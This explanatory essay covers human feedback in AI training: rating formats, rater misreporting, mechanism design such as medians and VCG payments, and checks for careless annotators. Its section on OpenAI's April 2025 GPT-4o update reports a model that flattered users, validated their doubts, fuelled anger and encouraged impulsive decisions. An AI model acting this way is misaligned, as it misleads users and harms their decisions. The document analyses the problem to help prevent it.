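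People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants read conversations between people and AI systems and rated flattery and agreement from 1 to 9. Their ratings were significantly higher for conversations with the more sycophantic version. However, they were rating other people's conversations, and it may be harder to notice flattery aimed at yourself.

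Separate questions work with comparisons as well. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 annotators compared pairs of tutoring conversations on four qualities, each on its own slide. One annotator preferred the AI tutor in 12 of 30 pairs for conciseness but in 27 for scaffolding, the step-by-step support a tutor gives a student. A single overall choice would have hidden that difference. Another annotator preferred the AI tutor in 15 to 18 pairs on every quality, which could mean that the tutors were about equally good or that the annotator based all four answers on one general impression.

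The halo effect is the main weakness of this approach, as it was in the staff appraisals. If a response's flattering tone raises its accuracy score from 4 to 5.5, that response ranks first again, and scoring accuracy separately has not helped.

It also matters whether the rater can judge the quality being rated. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study rated trust separately, and still trusted the accurate version less than the plain one. Their trust scores measured how the model came across. To measure accuracy, a developer would do better with raters who can check the facts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving AI judges a reference answer as well as named criteria, so that a confident but wrong response has less influence. This is advice rather than an experimental result.

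Finally, a form covers only the qualities its designer thought of. If raters in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues had scored accuracy, clarity and harmlessness, they would have given the responses full of "AI" high marks on all three, and the keyword would still have spread. Separate scores help most against distractors that developers already suspect, such as flattery, confidence and length.

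### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a well-known example of absolute feedback failing in practice. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

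Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which are absolute ratings with only two values. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. This suggests that rating responses separately does not reliably protect a model from flattery. Even on a two-value scale, a small preference for flattery shows in the average of enough votes.

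OpenAI also says that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A moderate change in weights could be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest response 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs signal puts the flattering one 1.5 points ahead. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest response leads by 0.25. With equal weights, it trails by 0.25, so training favours the flattering response.

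The episode isn't a clean test of the two formats. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say what kind of feedback the primary signal came from. The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and the people pressing the buttons were judging answers to their own prompts, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. Any of these could matter more than the format. The episode does show that separate ratings aren't enough to keep flattery out of a model.

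Comparisons didn't stop the update from launching either. OpenAI first tried the new model on a small number of users, and the results looked good on measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' response.

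In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The timing matters because someone who enjoyed praise for a bad business plan may feel differently once the business has failed. In its later account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy directly and could block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users liked it.

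## Raters who misreport to steer the model

Five people score two AI responses from 1 to 7. Four of them give response A a 5 and response B a 4. The fifth thinks A deserves a 4 and B a 5. If the fifth person reports those scores, the averages are 4.8 for A and 4.2 for B, so A wins. But if they report a 1 for A and a 7 for B, the averages become 4.2 and 4.6, and B wins.

Strategic misreporting by a rater changes how a model treats everyone who uses it, unlike faking a job application questionnaire, which changes only the applicant's own scores.

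The lie fails if the developer combines the answers differently. In a majority vote, A wins by at least four to one whatever the fifth person does. A also stays ahead if the developer compares the median (middle) scores, which are 5 for A and 4 for B. So the rule for combining answers matters as well as the format.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

With n raters, each point that one of them adds to B's score raises B's average by 1/n, anywhere on the scale. A rater who cares only about the result should therefore give the highest or lowest possible score. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards his real opinion. They compare this to a weather forecaster who overstates the chance of rain to get more influence over a combined forecast. A reward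 model trained on ratings has the same weakness because it learns to predict the average.

The fifth rater reported a gap of 6 points instead of the true gap of 1, which shifts the average gap by 5/n, where n is the number of raters. The shift is 1 point with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. But if a fifth of a large pool lies this way, the shift is 1 point again.

If all five raters exaggerate, A averages 5.8 and B 2.2, so A wins after all. But when every rater gives one response a 7 and the other a 1, the scores show only which response each rater prefers, as a comparison would. Exaggeration changes the result when some raters do it and others stay honest.

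Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied the same incentive among groups, such as hospitals that share one model. Each group reports how much it values every possible response, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and training favours the responses with the highest total. If one group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and another has the opposite values, the totals are equal and the trained model gives each response half the time. If the group that prefers A claims that B is worth 0, A's total is 0.5 higher than B's, and with β = 2 in the earlier formula for training, the model gives A 73% of the time. The lie raises that group's average value from 0.75 to 0.87 and lowers the other group's to 0.63. Sun and colleagues proved that such a lie benefits the group whatever the other groups report, as long as the group likes some responses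 more than others and truly values all of them above zero.

### What a vote protects against, and what it ignores

When raters choose between A and B, each vote counts once, however strongly the rater claims to feel. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting. The only possible lie is to vote for the response you like less, which can't help the one you prefer.

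Median scores don't have this guarantee. Suppose five raters give A scores of 6, 6, 3, 3 and 5 and, in the same order, give B scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 6. A wins by a median of 5 to 4. If the last rater, who prefers B, lowers A's score from 5 to 1, A's median drops to 3 and B wins. A median limits how far one extreme score can move the result, but a rater whose honest score is near the middle can still shift it. A majority vote would have chosen A three to two in both cases.

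*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for majority votes to a model that faces many choices between two responses. If the votes on each pair decide the outcome for that pair, and an extra vote for a response never counts against it, no rater can gain by voting dishonestly. The paper also shows that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can work like this. The trained model behaves as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater, so raters do best by reporting their real preferences.

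This guarantee holds only if raters always choose the response they prefer. Suppose four raters prefer A by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale and a fifth prefers B by the same amount. Each picks their favourite only 60% of the time, and A wins 56% of all comparisons. If the fifth rater starts to pick B every time, A's share falls to 48% and B wins. Raters can therefore exaggerate in comparisons too, by choosing their favourite more often than their real preferences imply.

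The guarantee also assumes that the finished model chooses between the same pairs of responses that the raters saw, and picks each response in proportion to the votes it received. Neither assumption holds for an assistant that developers have optimised to give the highest-reward response out of a huge number of possibilities.

Votes also don't capture genuine strong feelings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the poorer customers, the information could determine whether they can afford college.

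Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it. Four well-off students give A a 5 and B a 4, and one poor student honestly gives A a 1 and B a 7. These are the same ten numbers as in the opening example, so the developer can't tell from the scores whether the fifth rater is exaggerating or really needs the grant. In either case, averaging the scores picks the response the fifth rater prefers, and a majority vote picks the other one.

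Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that copying a randomly chosen rater can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. But when they calculated the loss for people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, it was limited in all four. Some of the 2,387 people who had judged AI responses would still have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

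### Voting for a bad response to defeat a good one

A majority vote is safe from strategic misreporting because it has only two possible winners. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance has one of two flaws. Either one voter always decides the result, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

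Standard training on pooled comparisons is open to this kind of lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average share of wins against the other responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. With plenty of data, and a reward model that can give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the following holds for every response A:

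average of 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_X))) = A's average share of wins

Here X stands for each response raters might compare with A. The left side increases with r_A, so the response with the highest average share of wins also gets the highest reward.

Suppose five raters compare three responses. Three prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five rank C last. The two who prefer B can make it win by picking C over A, while still comparing A and B honestly.

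| Share of wins | Honest answers | Two raters pick C over A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 60% |
| A against C | 100% | 60% |
| B against C | 100% | 100% |
| A's average | 80% | 60% |
| B's average | 70% | 70% |
| C's average | 0% | 20% |

A reward model fitted to the right-hand column scores B about 0.3 points above A. It predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but the raters chose A in 60% of the comparisons between the two.

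Two raters who sincerely thought A was the worst response would have given the same answers. B might then be a sensible winner, because nobody ranked it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours this kind of compromise.

They also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, under which the response that wins the most pairs comes first. In the example, A still wins both its pairs after the lie, so the lie fails. But lies can succeed under the Copeland rule too. Suppose three raters, Dana, Eli and Femi, rank the responses A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. A beats both rivals two to one. If Eli falsely picks C over A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a random draw has to settle the tie. If Eli values B at 7, A at 3 and C at 2, his lie raises the average value he gets from 3 to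 4.

Lies like these take more planning than exaggerated scores. A rater who exaggerates needs to know only which response he wants to win, but one who uses C against A also needs to know that C won't win and what the other raters are likely to do. If six raters split evenly between A and B, and all of them pick C over their favourite's rival, every response wins half of its comparisons, including C, which everyone thinks is the worst. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Keeping this method private may therefore protect comparisons more than ratings.

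Studies such as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) have found that a fairly small number of dishonest votes could reorder public leaderboards that rank AI models by pairwise comparison.

### One labeler against a hundred

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model how a person could lie consistently over a long series of comparisons. Each labeler receives a fixed set of pairs and has private weights for known features of a response, such as detail and warmth. The labeler's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and the Bradley-Terry model turns differences in reward into choices. A strategic labeler invents a set of weights and answers every pair as a person with those weights would. The labelers care about what the trained model does, and the developer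 wants the highest average reward across labelers.

In one of their examples, with the features named for clarity, response A has 0.5 of detail and 0.5 of warmth, while B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Ana gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth 0, and Ravi gives warmth 1 and detail 0. Their rewards add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins and Ana gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth, giving it a weight of -1, the total for A falls to 0.5, so B wins and she gets 0.75.

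A single labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose a hundred labelers each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and one more only wants the model to mention a certain brand. Response A has 0.99 units of accuracy. Response B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of brand mention and a full unit of semicolons, which nobody cares about. The brand's supporter pretends to give semicolons a weight of 10 by choosing the response with more of them almost every time. B's total is now 10, while A's is 100 * 0.1 * 0.99 = 9.9. The model learns to write B, the hundred honest labelers get nothing they wanted, and the liar gains 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler can deprive the group of nearly all the value it could have had.

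That proof concerns a method that estimates each labeler's reward separately and then adds the rewards. It also depends on the honest labelers having weak preferences, so that one claimed weight of 10 can match a hundred weights of 0.1. Pooling all the answers limits this attack because one person then supplies only one answer in 101. The honest labelers would choose A over B about 52.5% of the time, and a liar who always chose B would lower the overall figure only to 52.0%.

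### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward.

The proof treats training as an election. According to a later version of the theorem, which covers rules that use chance, a strategyproof rule must follow one voter, choose between two options fixed in advance, or randomly mix rules of these two kinds.

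Following one labeler and fixing two options in advance can both go badly wrong. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice would give a total of 9.9, but following any one labeler gives about 1. When there are many possible responses, two options fixed in advance will probably not include the good compromise.

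This limit holds even if the developer learns exactly what reward each labeler claims to get from every response, so neither collecting more data nor replacing comparisons with detailed ratings would remove it. But it describes the worst case, and results can be much better when labelers broadly agree.

### Taking the median of people's preferences

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It has three steps:

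- Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons, with a margin of error.
- For each feature, take the median weight across labelers.
- Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins of error.

In the semicolon example, a hundred labelers have a weight of 0 for semicolons, so the median is 0 whatever the last one claims. The median weight for accuracy is 0.1, and A wins.

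The main assumption is that a model can vary each feature independently, for example by giving as much detail as possible with any amount of warmth. The model will then push every feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on whether the median weight is positive or negative. A labeler who likes a feature can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like it more, because their weight is already positive. In practice, features often conflict. A response can't be both complete and very short, and Ana and Ravi had to choose between extra detail and some warmth.

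The method also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and that each labeler has judged enough varied pairs. The most a labeler can gain by lying is then proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per labeler, so quadrupling the answers halves the possible gain.

How far the trained model falls short of the best one depends on two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of answers each gives. Going from 10 labelers to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each labeler gives 16 times as many answers.

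The √(d/k) term also relies on the median being close to the average, which is reasonable if people's weights are spread evenly around the average. In the Pell Grant example, the weights for grant information might be -1 for each of the four well-off students and 6 for the poor one. The average is 0.4, but the median is -1, so the model would leave the grant out, even if a thousand more students were added in the same proportions.

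### Charging people for their influence

Economists have another remedy, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. It charges each person for the loss that their report causes everyone else.

In the opening example, the other four raters value A at 20 points in total and B at 16. Suppose a point is worth a dollar. If the fifth rater lies and B wins, the others lose 4 points, so he pays $4 for a result worth only $1 more to him. If he is honest, A wins and he pays nothing. The student who really values A at 1 and B at 7 would also pay $4, but for a result worth $6 more to her. VCG can therefore distinguish the liar from the student, which no rule based on the scores alone could do, but it requires payment from a student who can't afford college.

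Sun and colleagues adapted VCG to model training, which also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. With their payments, each group does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report, and this still holds approximately when the groups' preferences are measured with error. They had in mind groups that already share the cost of training, so it is easy to imagine charging them different amounts. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG to people who can say only which of two options they prefer.

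Charging raters is harder when they are contractors or ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and performance tests are not feasible with anonymous users, and a developer would also have difficulty collecting payments from them.

Developers could also pay raters for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage truthful answers to subjective questions when nobody can check them. But the payment has to outweigh whatever the rater would gain by lying. A bonus of a few dollars may persuade a rater with no stake in the result to be honest, or a bored one to make an effort, but it probably won't persuade a contractor whose own company is selling one of the models.

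### Giving accurate raters more influence

Hao and Duan avoid payments and use influence as the reward. In their model, labelers judge pairs over many rounds and report a probability that one response is better. After each round, the developer releases the updated model, learns which response customers actually preferred, and reduces each labeler's weight according to the error:

new weight = old weight * (1 - α * average of (reported probability - outcome)²)

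The outcome is 1 if customers preferred the response and 0 if they didn't, and α sets how fast weights fall. Suppose a labeler believes the probability that customers preferred the response is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 * 0.3² + 0.3 * 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, her expected squared error is 0.30. With five labelers, 100 rounds and the α that Hao and Duan recommend, an honest labeler ends up with about three times the weight of one who exaggerates like this every time.

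They also found that the median fails in their setting, because their labelers want influence for its own sake. If the developer uses only the middle report, labelers try to guess it, and the reports converge on a number that may be nobody's real opinion. In simulations with made-up labelers, the weighted scheme gradually approached the best labeler's performance, while averages and medians did not.

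The scheme might not stop a labeler with a cause, who could answer honestly about recipes and code for months to build up weight and then use that weight to lie about an election. Customers' preferences are also a questionable standard of accuracy. If customers like flattery, a labeler who marks it down will lose influence to one who correctly predicts they'll enjoy it.

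## Annotators who give little thought to the task

A contractor who wants to finish quickly can pick one of two responses without reading either, or rate every response a 4. The two habits damage the data differently, and a developer needs different checks to find them.

### What careless answers do to the data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The same formula describes a group in which a share q of people choose at random. If careful annotators pick response A with probability p, A's observed win rate is:

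Observed win rate = (1 - q) * p + q/2

When p is 80% and q is 0.3, A's observed win rate is 0.56 + 0.15, or 71%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the responses shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. If careful annotators would pick A 99% of the time, A's observed win rate is 84%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 to 1.7. A dangerous mistake that nearly every careful annotator would reject therefore looks much less serious than it is.

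Random clicks pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it, so A still comes out ahead. Hiring more annotators of the same kind makes the 71% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 80%.

Some careless annotators follow a rule instead. Suppose 30% always choose the left-hand response, and the developer always puts the new model's response there. If careful annotators prefer the new model only 40% of the time, its observed win rate is 0.7 * 0.4 + 0.3, or 58%, and the worse model wins. Putting each model on the left in half of the comparisons fixes this, because the annotators who always choose the left then split their votes evenly.

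Randomizing which side of the screen each response appears on doesn't help against annotators who always pick the longer response. Suppose 30% of annotators do this, and the other 70% are careful and prefer the better response 60% of the time. If the better response is the shorter one, it wins only 0.7 * 0.6, or 42%, of comparisons, whichever side it appears on.

Raters who want to avoid thinking about absolute ratings can most easily give everything the middle score. If careful raters give two responses average scores of 6 and 5, and 30% of raters give both a 4, the averages become 5.4 and 4.7, so the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.7. If each response has only one rater, the order can also change, because a careless rater may give the better response a 4 while a careful rater gives the other a 5.

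Constant scores also look reliable. Someone who gives everything a 4 will give a repeated response the same score, and two such people will agree perfectly. But ratings have an advantage over comparisons if each person scores both responses and the developer converts that person's scores into a choice. Constant scores then produce ties, which the usual training method drops, whereas a random click in a comparison always produces a winner.

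### How much carelessness a reward model can hide

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how bad labels affect reward models by training them on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons. A random click agrees with the careful choice half the time, so reversing 10% of labels has the same average effect as having 20% of annotators click at random.

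Reversing labels reduced the share of test pairs in which the smaller of his two reward models put the chosen response first. The share fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses fell much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Those rates correspond to roughly a third and two thirds of annotators clicking at random.

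The order of the responses also changed, which a smaller gap alone would not cause. With 10% of labels reversed, the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this.

Reversing half the labels leaves only noise. When a reward model trained on such labels was used to choose the best of 64 responses, the result was no better than a random choice, although the model's scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. It also tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Enough careless annotators could therefore leave a developer with a reward model that favors longer responses, even if none of the annotators did.

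Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. He takes this as a warning, because people are probably least attentive when two responses are close. But he reversed every label in the selected group, whereas random clicking would reverse only about half.

### Annotators who missed a swapped choice

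The same paper tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has changed your answer. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw 20 pairs of AI responses side by side and chose the better response in each pair. Ten of these choices were each followed by a new page that asked for a reason. Six of those pages showed the chosen response on its own, and four showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

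Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the rival response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The participants may still have had preferences. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it. In another 21%, the reasons matched the swapped response, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. The page also showed no second response for comparison, and some participants may have noticed the swap without mentioning it.

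The experiment undermines the common safeguard of asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices. This may not catch a misclick, because people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, since everyone made a choice before the swap and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers. The damage to reward models came from labels that Wu reversed by computer in a separate experiment. The study didn't test whether people would notice a changed rating more often than a swapped choice, because nobody gave scores.

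### Labels with no preference behind them

Even an attentive annotator sometimes has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record answers people gave only because the form required one. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

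In the PRISM ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored a polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

They attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people constructed on the spot. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like misreading, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

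We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these 44 cases, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. Boredom could also explain the scores for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, but an annotator can pass a check and still lose interest by the third greeting.

Averaging would cancel out unstable answers if they were pure noise, but a second dataset suggests that they can lean in one direction. When 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. However, the measure treated varied scores on a single theme, such as self-harm, as inconsistency, so a careful rater who saw that some prompts on the theme were worse than others could look inconsistent too.

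They recommend leaving greetings and other routine exchanges out of preference data, or asking only whether the response is acceptable. A hundred-point scale calls for finer distinctions than annotators make, but they can judge whether even a reply to "Hello" is acceptable. They also recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty.

The evidence comes from ratings, but the advice also matters for comparisons. If an annotator has to choose between "Hi there!" and "Hello!", the dataset records that choice in the same way as a considered judgment about medical advice.

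### Checks for comparisons and ratings

The simplest check is to show an annotator the same pair twice. In the model used by Liu and colleagues, the chance of getting the same answer both times is:

Agreement = 1/2 + η * (1 - δ)/2

Here η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully, and δ allows for people changing their minds even when they are careful. If η is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the annotator should give the same answer to a repeated pair about 82% of the time. Someone who clicks at random does so half the time and has about a 2% chance of matching on 15 or more of 20 repeated pairs.

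Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory. If a developer buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

When annotators see the same pair twice to check their consistency, the two responses should switch sides the second time. Otherwise, someone who always clicks on the left will get a perfect score. If the sides are switched, that person will pick a different response each time.

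Developers more often have an expert check a sample of the labels, which works badly when opinions differ. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer A, and the expert is one of them drawn at random. A careful annotator would agree with the expert 52% of the time (0.6 * 0.6 + 0.4 * 0.4), and someone clicking at random would agree 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four public datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. Repeating pairs avoids this problem because it compares each annotator's answers with their own earlier ones.

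Comparisons also allow a check for circular preferences. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those answers is doubtful. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so someone clicking at random produces a circle a quarter of the time. A careful person should produce fewer circles but may still produce some, because they may prefer A for its accuracy in one pair and C for its clarity in another.

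Ratings can't be circular, because numbers always have an order, but a developer can look at the spread of each person's scores. A spread of zero over a hundred varied responses reveals an annotator who always enters a 4. Someone who alternates between 3, 4 and 5 without reading passes that check, but will often score the same response differently when it is repeated. The developer needs both checks, because an annotator who always enters the same score passes the repeat check.

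Questions with known answers work in both formats. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, they should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option and so stand out even to someone who is skimming.

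For ratings, the test questions with known answers should include some very good and very bad responses, so that an annotator who always gives a 4 gets them wrong. For comparisons, the right answer should often be the shorter response. If the test questions are easy, an annotator who spots obvious errors at a glance can pass all of them and still guess whenever two responses are close.

### Consistent raters who are still wrong

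A rater who likes flattery may choose the flattering response every time, and a strategic rater may always favour his own company's model. Both will pass most checks for carelessness, as the table shows for comparisons.

| Annotator | Repeated pairs, sides reversed | Circular preferences | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Agrees half the time | A quarter of triples | Half right |
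| Always clicks on the left | Never picks the same response | A quarter of triples, if sides are random | Half right, if sides are random |
| Always picks the longer response | Always agrees | None | Wrong when the right answer is shorter |
| Prefers flattery | Usually agrees | Few | Wrong when the wrong answer flatters enough |
| Favours one company's model | Usually agrees | Few | Wrong only if that model gave the wrong answer and he doesn't spot the test |

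Only questions with known answers can catch the last three, and only if the developer has guessed the bias. To find raters who prefer flattery, for example, the developer needs questions where a wrong answer flatters and the right one doesn't. A strategic rater is harder to catch because he can answer honestly when he suspects a test or when the question is irrelevant to his aim.

Comparing annotators with one another can help identify one who differs from the rest, but that person may be honest and hold an unusual view. The comparison won't reveal a bias that most annotators share. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about annotators who interpret "helpful" in their own way. If they apply that interpretation every time, their answers are consistent but measure something other than what the developer asked about.

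### Estimating reliability from two unequal models

A chatbot company can't easily use these checks on ordinary users, who write their own prompts and won't answer the same one twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing them one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If μ is how often attentive users prefer the stronger model, and η is a particular user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then:

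P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η * (μ - 1/2)

Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 74% of the time and one user picks it 62% of the time. That user's η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. The estimate is rough for users who have made few choices. After 50 comparisons, chance typically shifts the 62% by about 7 points, which changes η by nearly 0.3. The method therefore estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and uses that variation when estimating each user's η.

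The researchers tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin flips. They trained a language model on everyone's choices and, separately, on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | All users | Most attentive, as estimated | Most attentive, if known |
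|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when the models were equally good, because attentive and careless users then pick each model equally often. A very large difference in quality makes careless users easier to find, but the researchers warn that such pairs can be worse for training.

Real users would be harder to sort into attentive and careless. The tests assume that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's short answers would look careless. A user who always picks the longer response would look attentive if the stronger model writes more. The filter can also miss bias, since it will favor users who like flattery if the stronger model flatters more.

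### Paying for care

Developers who catch careless annotators only afterwards have already wasted money on their labels, so they may prefer to reward care from the start. Liu and colleagues analysed two ways to do this. A company might pay a $10 bonus to anyone who gives the same answer on at least 16 of 20 repeated pairs, or 50 cents for each match.

They compared each scheme with an ideal in which the company could see directly how careful each annotator was. With n checked pairs, the shortfall from that ideal is proportional to 1/√(n * log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus and to 1/n for payment per match. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to slightly less than half with the bonus and to a quarter with payment per match. No scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

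The bonus does worse because it encourages extra care only near the threshold. Someone who expects 19 matches gains little from trying harder, and someone who expects 8 may give up. With payment per match, each additional match earns either annotator 50 cents.

The shortfall arises because annotators dislike uncertain pay, and a careful person can still lose money through bad luck on a few checked pairs. If annotators cared only about their average pay, payment per match could reach the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from mathematical analysis and calculations with assumed values for effort and pay, not from tests on workers.

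The model also assumes that careless people answer at random. If a developer pays for self-agreement, though, the easiest way to earn the full $10 is to pick the longer response every time, which produces 20 matches out of 20 without any reading. Paying for correct answers to hidden test questions prevents this, provided that length doesn't predict the correct answers.
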